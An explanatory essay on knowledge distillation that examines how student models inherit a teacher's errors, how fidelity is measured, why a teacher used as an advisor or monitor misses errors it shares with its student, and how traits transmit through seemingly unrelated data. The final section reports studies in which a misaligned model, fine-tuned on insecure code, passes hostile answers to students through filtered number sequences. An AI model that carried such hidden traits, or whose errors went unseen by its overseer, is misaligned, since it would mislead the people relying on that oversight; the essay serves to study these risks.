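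Stored text records only what the teacher chose, so a student trained on it can also fail to learn the teacher's doubts. Cui and Pei (2026) found in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that training on single responses makes a student's answers vary too little, and that averaging several responses from the teacher helps.

The student's own mistakes are also a problem when it makes them confidently. In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the correction to a word's score is proportional to one minus the probability that the student gives the word. For the same disagreement with the teacher, a word at 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the correction that a word at 0.5 gets. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this systematically weakens the teacher's influence where the student is already confident. Some mistakes that the teacher could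 have corrected may therefore survive training, and because the student is confident, it won't ask about them either.

Perfect calibration would not solve the problem. If the office agent reported 95% confidence in each of its 10,000 actions, it would be perfectly calibrated, because it gets 500 of them wrong. But a rule to ask the mentor when confidence is below 90% would never apply. The agent needs to be less confident about the actions it gets wrong than about the others, but on inherited errors its training pushed it towards the teacher's answer.

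### The example when the agent decides whether to ask

Suppose, again with invented rates, that the agent consults the advisor on half of its own 200 slips and none of its 300 inherited errors. The advisor sees 100 slips and misses about one. The other 100 slips and all the inherited errors go unchecked, so about 401 of the 500 errors go uncaught, compared with 302 when the advisor reviewed every action.

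The firm might respond by replacing the teacher with the unrelated advisor from the earlier example, which errs independently on 4% of actions.

| Uncaught errors out of 500 | Teacher as advisor | Unrelated advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides when to ask | 401 | 404 |
| Advisor reviews every action | 302 | 20 |

As long as the agent decides when to ask, changing the advisor makes almost no difference, because the agent never brings the inherited errors to either advisor. The unrelated advisor does slightly worse only because it misses about four of the 100 slips it sees. It does better than the teacher when a rule triggers the check, such as a requirement to review every deletion. Reminding the agent to ask more often would lower the teacher's figure from 401 towards 302, but no further unless the teacher can recognise errors it would make itself.

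### Giving the overseer more time, copies or tools

In the cases so far, the teacher has been no more capable as an advisor than it was as a teacher. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, offers a way around this. It trains a model on hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person and a model, M, answer questions together as an amplified system, Amp(M). Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), then repeat the process with the improved M. They can also use Amp(M) to oversee M.

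The overseer and the imitator may then share the same weights and still differ in ability. In the accounting firm, an amplified advisor would not have to decide in one step whether a file can be discarded. One copy of the model could search the correspondence for the last day of work, another could look up the retention rule, and a third could count the years. A copy given the text of the rule might answer that the six years start when the firm stops working for the client, contradicting the answer the model would have given from memory. The theorems could treat this stronger system as the mentor, which would make matching the mentor a higher standard.

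Splitting up the question helps only if the model answers the parts more reliably than the whole. If every copy answers the retention question from memory, every copy will give the invoice date, so the gain in this case comes from the rule book, not the number of copies. Somebody also has to notice that the rule book conflicts with the model's habit and decide correctly between them. A person does this in the basic version but, according to the overview, need not take part every time. If the model combines the answers itself, it may reject the rule book's version as the mistake. Christiano and colleagues tested their method in algorithmic environments, which reveals little about how it would handle a legal rule that the model remembers imperfectly.

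The advisor also needs the extra time and tools while the agent is working. An advisor without tools, like the one Anthropic offers, cannot open the rule book. Even a stronger advisor can only catch errors in actions it sees. Suppose the extra time and tools let it recognise 240 of the 300 inherited errors. If it reviews every action, about 62 errors go uncaught instead of 302. If the agent decides when to ask, and never doubts the invoice rule, about 401 still go uncaught.

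## How closely do distilled students agree with their teachers?

The accounting firm's losses depend heavily on one invented number, the 300 errors that the agent inherited from its teacher. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would inherit all its errors, while one that matched less closely might inherit few. Researchers call this closeness fidelity. Copying a wrong answer raises fidelity as much as copying a right one.

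### Two measures of fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which teacher and student give their highest probability to the same answer:

top-1 agreement = (cases with the same top answer) / (all cases)

The other common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares all the probabilities. If p_T(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y and p_S(y) is the student's, then for a single case

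KL(teacher ‖ student) = sum over all y of p_T(y) × ln(p_T(y) / p_S(y))

Researchers then average this over the cases. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as the student gives less probability to answers the teacher favours. Here are two invented cases from the accounting firm, with probabilities for deleting a file, archiving it and asking someone:

| | Teacher | Student | Same top answer? | KL |
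|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Yes | 0.0915 |
| File B | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.05 | No | 0.0002 |

Top-1 agreement is 50%, and the average KL divergence is about 0.046. Almost all of that divergence comes from file A, which both models would delete. On file B, their probabilities are nearly identical, but the teacher would delete the file and the student would archive it. An advisor that objects whenever it would have acted differently would object only on file B, so top-1 agreement is the more relevant measure for such an advisor.

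KL matters more for the student's confidence. Its value depends on which model comes first in the formula, and developers train with both versions. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), which analyses a toy model of language, training with the version above makes the student less confident than its teacher. The reversed version makes the student more confident than its teacher, until the teacher becomes too hard to imitate. The choice of version could therefore affect how often an agent is unsure enough to consult its advisor.

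### Why accurate models agree anyway

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how agreement can mislead. In it, three unrelated models are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of cases, because they can both be right on at most 55% and both be wrong on at most 5%. The 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. The 75% model would therefore look like the better copy of the 95% model, although neither it nor the 55% model was trained to copy another model.

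Stanton and colleagues control for this by distilling a student from a separately trained teacher in the same way, then measuring how often that student agrees with the original teacher. Suppose the original teacher's own student agrees with it 85% of the time. If the other teacher's student agrees with it 60% of the time, distilling from the original teacher rather than the other one raised agreement by 25 points. If the other teacher's student agrees with it 84% of the time, the gain was only one point.

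In the image experiments, another teacher's students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from what the teachers had in common, such as their task. If an agent agrees almost as often with a separately trained model of the same kind as with its own teacher, a firm that switches to that model as its advisor may not get a much more independent check.

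A small difference in agreement can still hide a lot of copying, though, as the firm's 300 inherited errors showed.

### Identical networks that still disagree

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy task, recognising handwritten digits. They trained a small network called LeNet-5 on only 200 images, which made it about 85% accurate, and then distilled it into a second network with the same architecture, using up to several hundred thousand images. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have repeated at least 14 of every 15 teacher mistakes.

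The result was very different for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher and student again had the same architecture, so the student could have matched the teacher exactly. But even after the researchers added tens of thousands of synthetic images to the training data, the two agreed on less than 80% of test images.

With little distillation data, the student was also more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added data, fidelity rose and accuracy fell, because a student can only be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

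Fidelity was also low on data other than small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a ResNet-50 student agreed with a ResNet-50 teacher 85.5% of the time. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a student agreed with its teacher 86.5% of the time.

### Too little data, or incomplete training?

The students may have disagreed with their teacher because they had not seen enough of its answers. To test this, Stanton and colleagues distilled a group of five networks using many kinds of altered images, including rotated, recoloured and blended ones. The best method reached 86% agreement, but softening the teacher's probabilities, so that unlikely answers counted for more in training, had already given 84.5% with only the usual flips and crops. Distilling on images that the teacher had never trained on improved fidelity slightly, but agreement never rose much above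 85%.

The other explanation is that training never reaches the best solution. In that case the student should disagree with the teacher even on the data used for distillation, and it did. Agreement on the distillation data was 95% with 50,000 synthetic images. It was 60% with a combination of rotations, flips and colour changes, although this combination gave better agreement on new images than some milder ones did. Training on more varied data gives the student more information about its teacher but makes the teacher harder to match.

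Longer training helped only a little. For the smaller ResNet-20, 300 passes through the data gave 79% agreement on the training images, and 5,000 passes gave 83%. A perfect match was possible, since a student with the teacher's weights would agree with it exactly. The researchers therefore started students from mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training still ended in a poor match. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

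Agreement on new images was 77% whether or not the student started from the teacher's *initial* random weights. So a shared starting point helped only when it was close to the finished teacher's weights. If the experiment carries over to language models, an agent made by copying its teacher's weights and training the copy further could match the teacher far more closely than one trained from scratch.

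### Fidelity when data are scarce

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that whether a student can benefit from distillation without copying its teacher closely depends on how much data the student gets. They trained students in pairs, one on the teacher's probabilities and one on the correct labels, with everything else the same. The student trained on labels provides a baseline for how much a student would agree with the teacher without distillation.

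Distillation helped most when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with a tenth of the training data, but by only about two percentage points with all of it. Across several image datasets, the gain was larger where distillation had also increased the student's agreement with its teacher, although agreement always stayed below 100%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that when examples are few, much of the benefit of distillation comes from the student becoming more like the teacher.

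Some students saw up to 20 times as much data as their teacher had trained on, but their agreement with it still levelled off below 100%, even when the student was the larger network. At that scale, the distilled students' accuracy also levelled off near the teacher's, and training on correct labels overtook distillation in accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these runs.

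### Measurements on language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured agreement between students and teachers in Qwen and Llama language models. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, the smallest Qwen student (0.5 billion parameters) gave the same final answer as the largest teacher (14 billion) 74% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after distillation.

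Distillation also raised the student's accuracy, from 76% to between 86% and 91% depending on the method. The teacher was right 96% of the time, so a student that solved more problems would agree with it more often even without copying it. Ramesh and colleagues compare the distilled student with a fine-tuned one but not with a student of an independent teacher, so the 11-point rise in agreement doesn't show how much the student copied.

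The accuracy figures do, however, limit how many of the student's errors could be inherited. The best distilled student got 53 of the 600 problems wrong, and the teacher got 23 wrong. Even if the student missed all 23 of the problems the teacher missed, the teacher got the student's other 30 right. Any teacher that is much more accurate than its student must likewise be right on many of the problems the student gets wrong.

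The study compared reasoning using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two texts share. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, distillation raised the smallest student's score against the teacher from 47 to 51. Students with higher BLEU scores were no more accurate on these problems (rank correlation 0.01). Ramesh and colleagues conclude that students can improve without adopting the teacher's reasoning.

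BLEU compares wording, though, which is a poor guide to whether two models reason alike. In one of the paper's examples, the student follows the teacher's steps closely but works out 28 × 4 as 56, a mistake the teacher didn't make. The score is high even though the student's answer is wrong. In another example, the two models reach the same correct answer by completely different steps.

More recently, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B in two ways and compared the models token by token. The student fine-tuned on the teacher's text had the same most likely next token as the teacher 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the student trained by on-policy distillation. But the on-policy student was closer to the teacher in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL, at 0.0147 compared with 0.0172 for the fine-tuned student.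 The divergence before distillation was 0.0170, so fine-tuning left the student's probabilities about as far from the teacher's as they had been.

Dong and colleagues measured each student on its own text, so part of the difference may come from the text. The fine-tuned student's predictions were also far more confident than before on a fixed list of reasoning words. It may not have matched the teacher's uncertainty, even though it chose similar tokens.

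A student that agrees with its teacher on 94% of tokens may not agree on 94% of decisions. In a 500-token answer, the teacher would have chosen a different token in about 30 places. Most of these differences might be harmless changes of wording, but one might change what the agent does, for example by introducing the word "delete".

### How many shared errors can a fidelity score hide?

When there are only two possible answers, agreement and accuracy together are enough to work out how often both models are wrong. Each disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong, while a shared error counts once in each model's error rate. Therefore

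shared errors = (student's error rate + teacher's error rate − disagreement rate) / 2

In the firm's example, this gives (5% + 4% − 2.96%) / 2 = 3.02%, the 302 uncaught errors out of 10,000 actions.

The same formula applies to the film reviews. The teacher was wrong on 20.6% of reviews, the student was wrong on 19.6%, and they disagreed on 13.5%. Both were therefore wrong on about 13.4% of reviews, which is 68% of the student's errors. If the two models' errors had been independent, the teacher would have been wrong on only 21% of the reviews the student got wrong. Phi, the correlation between their errors, is about 0.58, close to the 0.66 in the firm's example. If the teacher were the advisor and missed every error it would make itself, it would miss about two-thirds of the student's errors.

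When there are more than two possible answers, the student and teacher can choose different wrong ones, so the figures give only a range for how often they make the same error. In the ImageNet experiment, somewhere between 43% and 72% of the student's errors matched the teacher's wrong label.

Neither result shows that the teacher caused the shared errors, because hard cases could also produce them. Language models that were not distilled from one another can share errors just as much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. They were 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The task was different, so the closeness to 0.58 is a coincidence.

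Agreement on a particular wrong answer needs its own chance baseline. Assuming that models guess at random sets this baseline too low, because a model may favour certain positions in a list of options, which makes chance matches more common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore calculates the baseline from each model's own pattern of wrong answers. In its small, exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models on 46 science questions, all four models answered D to a question whose official answer was B. They may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

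### Disagreements that do not help

If an agent distilled from its advisor does not match it perfectly, the advisor may be able to catch some of the agent's mistakes. This only works if the two models disagree where the agent is wrong, and their disagreements may instead fall on its correct answers.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models to predict the products of chemical reactions. The teacher, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was given 40,000 reactions with their recorded products and wrote an explanation of each reaction. The students learned from these explanations and the recorded products. On 5,000 new reactions, the larger student was 79.0% accurate after distillation, while the teacher, no longer shown the products, was 57.4% accurate.

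Many of the test questions left out the reagent that drives the reaction, and the teacher typically predicted no reaction. Its students did not learn this mistake from distillation, because they had learned from the recorded products.

The larger student must have been right and its teacher wrong on at least 1,080 of the reactions. If the teacher were the advisor and flagged every answer that differed from its own, it would raise at least 1,080 false alarms. The student made only 1,050 errors, so most of the flags would be wrong even if the teacher caught every error.

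False alarms also do harm if the agent gives in to them. Aneesh and colleagues told the smaller student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. By the end of its training, the student was 9.2 percentage points less accurate after being told this than after a neutral request to review its work.

The smaller student copied the teacher's style closely, even though its answers were quite different. Before distillation, it used phrases such as "let me reconsider" in every explanation. The teacher used them in 11% of the training explanations, and after distillation the student used them in 13%.

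Disagreement between teacher and student may not show where the student made a mistake. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) measured this disagreement, as KL divergence, before, during and after the student's first incorrect action. When the student continued from the teacher's earlier steps, disagreement was concentrated on the error. When it continued from its own earlier steps, as a deployed agent does, disagreement was more spread out, and a larger share of it came before the error.

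Many disagreements are about things that don't matter. Suppose the accounting firm's agent and advisor choose different archive folders for 1,000 of the actions they both get right, and either folder would do. Their measured agreement would fall from 97% to 87%, but the same 302 errors would go uncaught.

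## Which of the teacher's mistakes does the student copy?

A student can fail on the same cases as its teacher because those cases are hard. To find out what the student copied, researchers can train it with and without the teacher and compare its mistakes. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) did this for 30 combinations of teacher and student in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*

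### A better student and a weaker check

The models in the study sort jets, the sprays of particles that detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record after protons collide. The aim is to pick out jets from top quarks and reject background jets, which come from lighter quarks and gluons. Each model estimates the probability that a jet came from a top quark and accepts the jet if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the model accepted half of the real top jets, then counted the background jets it accepted by mistake.

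Six teachers each trained five students, most of them far smaller than their teachers. The students learned from both the teacher's probabilities (weighted 0.7) and the correct labels (weighted 0.3). For comparison, each student also trained on the labels alone.

In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. But it also made far fewer of the mistakes that the teacher avoids, and this improvement always outweighed the copying. These are the average counts for one student, a standard transformer, and the strongest teacher:

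| Background jets the student accepted | Without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher also accepts them | 211 | 235 |
| Teacher rejects them | 303 | 100 |
| Total mistakes | 514 | 335 |
| Share the teacher also accepts | 41% | 70% |

Distillation removed about a third of the student's mistakes. If the teacher checked every jet the student accepts and objected whenever it would have rejected the jet itself, it would miss 41% of the mistakes made by the student trained without it and 70% of those made by the student it trained. The number of mistakes that get past both models would rise slightly, from 211 to 235, even though the distilled student makes fewer mistakes on its own. The same is true of the other 29 pairs, with more mistakes getting past both models in every one.

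The counts leave out real top jets, so they don't show how often the teacher would object to a correct acceptance. A distilled student agrees with its teacher more often, so it would probably cause fewer of these false alarms, and a user might tolerate 24 extra misses in return.

Most of the 235 shared mistakes were not copied. Even without learning from the teacher, the student made 211 of the teacher's mistakes, presumably because those jets are hard to tell apart. Distillation increased the number of shared mistakes by a net 24, so correcting the teacher's training answers would probably have reduced the overlap only a little.

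Hard cases cannot explain all of the overlap between the student's mistakes and the teacher's. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had accepted it. The jet is equally hard to classify whichever teacher the student had, so the difference must come from the teacher.

Copying the teacher did the most harm on the examples where the teacher performed worst. Agarwal and colleagues looked at the tenth of top jets that received the lowest probabilities from the strongest teacher, which misclassified about half of them as background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on this group, but distillation made students more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

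A student can also be too small to copy much. A transformer with about 1,200 parameters was no closer to its teacher with distillation than without it, and no more accurate. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model and output only yes or no, so the percentages may not apply to an office agent.

### One planted error, two ways of training

The jet students learned from probabilities that the researchers had stored in advance. In on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades text that the student writes, a detail of the training method can determine whether the student copies a mistake at all. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with their planted error, a list that ends one item early.

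In their main task, a model receives eight products or product reviews and returns a list with a score for each. The altered teachers stopped after the seventh item in 19–22% of their samples, while the students almost never did. Li and colleagues then trained each student in two ways, both of which begin with the student writing its own list:

- In reverse-KL training, the usual form, the teacher grades the tokens that the student chose.
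- In forward-KL training, the teacher proposes a token of its own at each position in the student's list, and the student learns to predict that token.

The names refer to the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL is KL(teacher ‖ student), and reverse KL is KL(student ‖ teacher).

After 42 training steps of 128 lists each, forward-KL training had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Reverse-KL training with the same teachers, prompts and learning rate had raised it by less than 0.05 points. The two methods differed in the same way when the error was a repeated item or either of two kinds of error in database queries, although one of the query errors took 84 steps to appear on the ordinary training prompts.

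In both cases, the teacher gave about a 20% probability to ending the list after the seventh item. Forward-KL training therefore showed the student that ending about one time in five. Under reverse-KL training, the teacher could grade an early ending only if the student produced one, and the student hardly ever did.

Li and colleagues also tried a version of reverse-KL training in which the teacher grades every possible token, including those the student did not choose. The students still learned almost nothing of the error in 42 steps, because the update multiplies each token's grade by the student's own probability of choosing it.

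### Why a rare mistake spreads slowly

Suppose the student and the teacher can each either end the list early or continue it. The student ends it early with probability p, and the teacher does so with probability q. The student's network computes a score for each option, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of ending early, ln(p/(1 − p)). To make the error more common, training has to raise the log-odds.

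Under reverse KL, the grade for ending the list is ln(q/p), and the grade for continuing is ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Call the difference between these grades G. It simplifies to

G = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

On average, a training step changes the score of each option by the student's probability of choosing it, multiplied by the amount by which its grade exceeds the average grade. The grade for ending the list exceeds the average by (1 − p)G, so its score rises by p(1 − p)G. The score for continuing falls by the same amount. The log-odds therefore change by

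reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × G

Under forward KL, the teacher proposes ending the list with probability q, while the student expects it with probability p. The score for ending the list rises by q − p on average, and the score for continuing falls by q − p, so the log-odds change by

forward KL: 2(q − p)

Both expressions are then multiplied by the learning rate. For p = 0.0007 and q = 0.2, they give

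reverse KL: 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × (−1.386 + 7.264) ≈ 0.0082

forward KL: 2 × (0.2 − 0.0007) ≈ 0.399

The push towards the error is about 48 times as strong under forward KL. The difference shrinks quickly if the student already makes the error more often:

| Student's starting probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.0082 | 0.399 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 0.03 | 0.122 | 0.340 |
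| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.200 |

The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 1 as well as when it is close to 0. Reverse-KL training therefore protects a student from teacher errors it would rarely make itself, but is slow to correct mistakes the student makes with great confidence, as Cao and colleagues found. For the accounting firm, this method could keep the agent from copying an unfamiliar teacher error but leave the agent's own confident mistakes uncorrected.

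To test whether the size of the update explains the result, Li and colleagues changed it directly. In the reverse-KL version that grades every token, they enlarged the update at the decision after the seventh item to match forward KL's and left every other update alone. The error then appeared in every run, at a rate of about 20% for a Qwen3 student and 24% for a Llama student. When they instead shrank forward KL's update at that decision to the size of reverse KL's, the Qwen3 student acquired the error about half as often as before and the Llama student never did.

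The formulas predict the direction and end point of training better than its speed. Both are zero when p equals q, so either method should eventually bring the student to the teacher's error rate. With one constant fitted to the data, the reverse-KL formula predicted that a Qwen3 student would gain 1.7 points in 42 steps, or 9.3 points at ten times the learning rate. The measured gains were 0 and 0.1 points. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim to predict how fast the student learns. The formulas treat each decision separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for many decisions, so training on one can change another.

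### When reverse KL passes the error on

Longer training can remove the protection. Over 210 steps of reverse-KL training, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the error, and by the end they made it in 17–20% of samples. The other five never made it in more than one sample in 800. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs came to make the error about as often as the teacher. A developer who finds no early endings after 42 steps therefore can't assume that the student will still avoid them after 210.

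Protection also depends on the student very rarely making the error before training. In a Qwen3 student that initially ended lists early in 0.11% of its samples, the error rate rose 11.7 points within 42 steps, while in one that started at 0.05% it rose only 1 point. For a larger student, from the Qwen3.5 family, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. Tests can easily miss errors this rare. If a student makes an error in 0.11% of samples, a 1,000-sample test will contain no example of it about a third of the time.

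The invoice rule may well be an error of this kind. Counting from the last invoice is an easy mistake, and a student could plausibly make it now and then before it learns from the teacher. Reverse-KL training could then reinforce it.

A student can also copy an error along with a change it needs. Li and colleagues prepared a student that never ended lists early but often ran past the end of them. The altered teacher ended lists more readily, so reverse-KL training corrected the overrun but also raised early endings by 9 points. An unaltered teacher corrected the overrun just as completely without passing on the error. Similarly, an office agent that keeps too many old files might learn from its teacher to delete more of them, but also pick up the wrong date.

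Some developers push a student beyond its teacher by exaggerating the ways the teacher differs from the student's starting point. If the student has begun to copy a mistake, this method exaggerates the mistake too. Under a strong version of the method, one student went from ending 1.3% of its lists early to ending about 49% early, although its teacher made this error in only 19% of samples.

Mixing forward KL into reverse KL training removes much of reverse KL's protection. Even with just 5% forward KL, the error rate rose by nearly 10 points. In a maths experiment with larger batches and a higher learning rate, reverse-KL students adopted many of the teacher's ordinary phrases that had not appeared in any of 1,024 samples taken before training. The slow spread of the planted errors therefore doesn't show that reverse KL slows the learning of every behaviour the student lacks.

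### A copied error may still be catchable

A student can learn to make errors in the same place as its teacher without learning the same wrong answer. In one experiment, the teacher replaced the seventh item's identifier with an invented ten-token code in 18.5% of samples. After forward-KL training, the student wrote an identifier absent from the input 12.3% of the time, but never the teacher's code. An advisor that compared the student's answer with its own would detect the difference.

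How consistently the teacher makes a mistake also matters. A teacher that ends one list in five early at random could check a student's short list by writing its own and comparing the two. Its own list would usually be complete, so it would catch about 80% of the missing items. The accounting firm's teacher applies the invoice rule every time, so the same check would never expose the mistake.

Testing can also hide a copied error. Developers often evaluate a model with greedy decoding, in which it always takes its most probable next token. If ending a list early has a probability of 20% and continuing has 80%, the model always continues. Li and colleagues' Qwen3 students produced almost perfect lists under greedy decoding, but in ordinary samples they made the teacher's error about as often as the teacher did. Li and colleagues recommend also testing distilled students on samples, and measuring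 before distillation how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors.

### Using the teacher to correct the student

Another approach keeps a biased teacher but changes what it teaches. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) compares ordinary matching, where the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions, with a method where the teacher learns to predict the student's errors.

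Suppose the teacher is an accounting model that estimates how many hours a tax return will take, and the way it was fitted makes every prediction 20% too low. If the correct answer is 10 hours, the teacher predicts 8, and a student that matches it perfectly also predicts 8. Training the student on more of the teacher's predictions won't help, because they are all too low.

The alternative works in rounds:

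1. Compare the student's predictions with known correct answers. Here the student is 2 hours too low.
2. Train the teacher to predict these errors. It makes this prediction 20% too small as well, so it estimates the shortfall at 1.6 hours.
3. Correct the student by that amount, which brings it to 9.6 hours, and repeat.

In the next round, the student is 0.4 hours too low and the teacher estimates the error as 0.32, so the student moves to 9.92. The teacher is still just as biased, but its bias applies to a smaller error each round. In the full method, the student must also stay within its own class of functions after each correction.

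Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be permanent. They construct regression problems in which the teacher has a fixed bias and the developer can tune the student freely. If n is the number of labelled examples, σ² the variance of the noise and R the maximum size of the function to be learned, the average squared error of the corrected student is at most a constant times

R² × (σ²/(nR²))^(2β/(2α + 1))

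The number α describes how complex the problem is on the teacher's data, and β describes how complex it is on the student's. If both are 1, the exponent is 2/3, so a thousand times as many examples reduce the bound a hundredfold. No method can improve on the bound for these problems by more than a constant factor. With ordinary matching, the worst-case error never falls below a fixed multiple of R², no matter how many examples the teacher has or how the developer tunes the student.

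The proof covers kernel regression, a statistical method far simpler than a language model. In a simulation with small neural networks, the teacher had only two hidden units, so it could represent only crude functions. The student that matched the teacher stopped improving at a high error, while the corrected student kept improving with more data.

The largest obstacle to using this method on an agent is that it requires correct answers. The accounting firm would have to know when work ended for enough of its clients, and a developer who knew that could train the agent on those dates directly. The method is more useful when labels exist for some kinds of case and the agent will work on others, because the teacher can apply what it learns about the student's errors on the labeled cases to the unlabeled ones. If this worked, the agent would share fewer mistakes with its teacher. The unchanged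 teacher would then be better at catching the agent's remaining mistakes, though it would also object to correct answers wherever its old bias applied.

### When the teacher lacks something entirely

The correction works in the example because the teacher detects 80% of the shortfall each time. A teacher that detected none of it would leave it uncorrected. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses a student trained in the ordinary way on a teacher with this kind of complete gap.

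In the model, the true rule, the teacher and the student are all simple neural networks. The true rule depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. In the accounting firm, this might be advisory work after the last invoice. If the teacher's decisions never depend on such work, its outputs contain no information about it, and a student that learns only from those outputs cannot discover that the work matters.

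For a given input, let t₀ be the correct output, t the teacher's and s the student's. The study tracks two errors:

imitation error = ½ × average of (t − s)²

true error = ½ × average of (t₀ − s)²

Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor raises the student's true error but does not affect its training or its imitation error. True error rises more steeply when the true rule is more complex. A developer who tracked only how well the student matched its teacher would see the same training curve whether the missing factor was trivial or decisive.

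A student can also fail because it is too small to imitate the teacher well. Its imitation error then stays high, and a larger student may help. If the imitation error is low but the true error is high, the problem lies with the teacher, and a larger student would only copy the teacher's mistakes more exactly. Hara and Hino propose using the difference between the two errors to tell these failures apart.

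A developer needs correct answers to measure the true error, and the teacher cannot supply them. The teacher would also have difficulty finding these mistakes as an advisor, because they depend on a factor it ignores.

### Students that outgrow their teachers

A student can outperform its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and co-authors at OpenAI trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong students were consistently more accurate than their teachers. With a GPT-2-level teacher and an extra training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

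Burns and co-authors favoured the explanation that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak model's answers mainly show it which task to perform. An accounting agent that had learned the retention rule in pretraining might follow it despite some wrong examples from its teacher. If the agent had encountered only the invoice rule, it would have no better knowledge to use.

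Whether the student copies a mistake also depends on whether the mistake follows a pattern. Hara and Hino cite earlier mathematical models in which a student trained by a teacher with random errors ends up closer to the truth than the teacher, provided the developer chooses a suitable learning rate. Suppose a teacher archives ten similar files and misfiles two at random. A student that learns the usual pattern will file all ten correctly. But if the teacher misfiles every client with late advisory work, the student will learn that pattern as readily as a correct one.

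More recent students have become more accurate than their teachers with the help of correct answers. For example, the chemistry students of Aneesh and colleagues learned from recorded reaction products. In the jet study, all five students of the weakest teacher surpassed it. Distillation improved even two students that had already been more accurate than this teacher. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the correct labels and to the teacher's probabilities, which make a student less likely to become overconfident in any single label.

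A student that outperforms its teacher can still share most of its remaining mistakes with that teacher. The weakest jet teacher accepted about 510 background jets by mistake. The transformer it trained accepted 459, including 372 that the teacher had also accepted. If the teacher were used to check this student, it would catch only the other 87 mistakes, or 19%, compared with 36% of the mistakes made by the same transformer trained without that teacher.

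## Can a student inherit traits that its training data do not show?

A teacher that ends lists early produces short lists, so a developer who knew about the error could find the bad examples and remove them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed that removing every visible sign of a trait may not stop a student from inheriting it. They trained students only on numbers written by a teacher with a preference for owls, and the students developed the same preference. They call this subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it.

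### Owls in the numbers

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) stating that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. They removed any reply that broke the number format and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student then trained on these without seeing the owl prompt. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

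Cloud and colleagues ran two controls to check whether training on any teacher's numbers would change the model's answers about animals. Numbers from a teacher with no owl prompt caused no comparable shift. Numbers from teachers that preferred other animals did not increase how often the model chose owls, and in many cases reduced it.

Cloud and colleagues then tested a more dangerous trait. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code makes it broadly misaligned, so it sometimes gives hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. They had this model write numbers and removed every reply containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining replies gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for students of aligned teachers.

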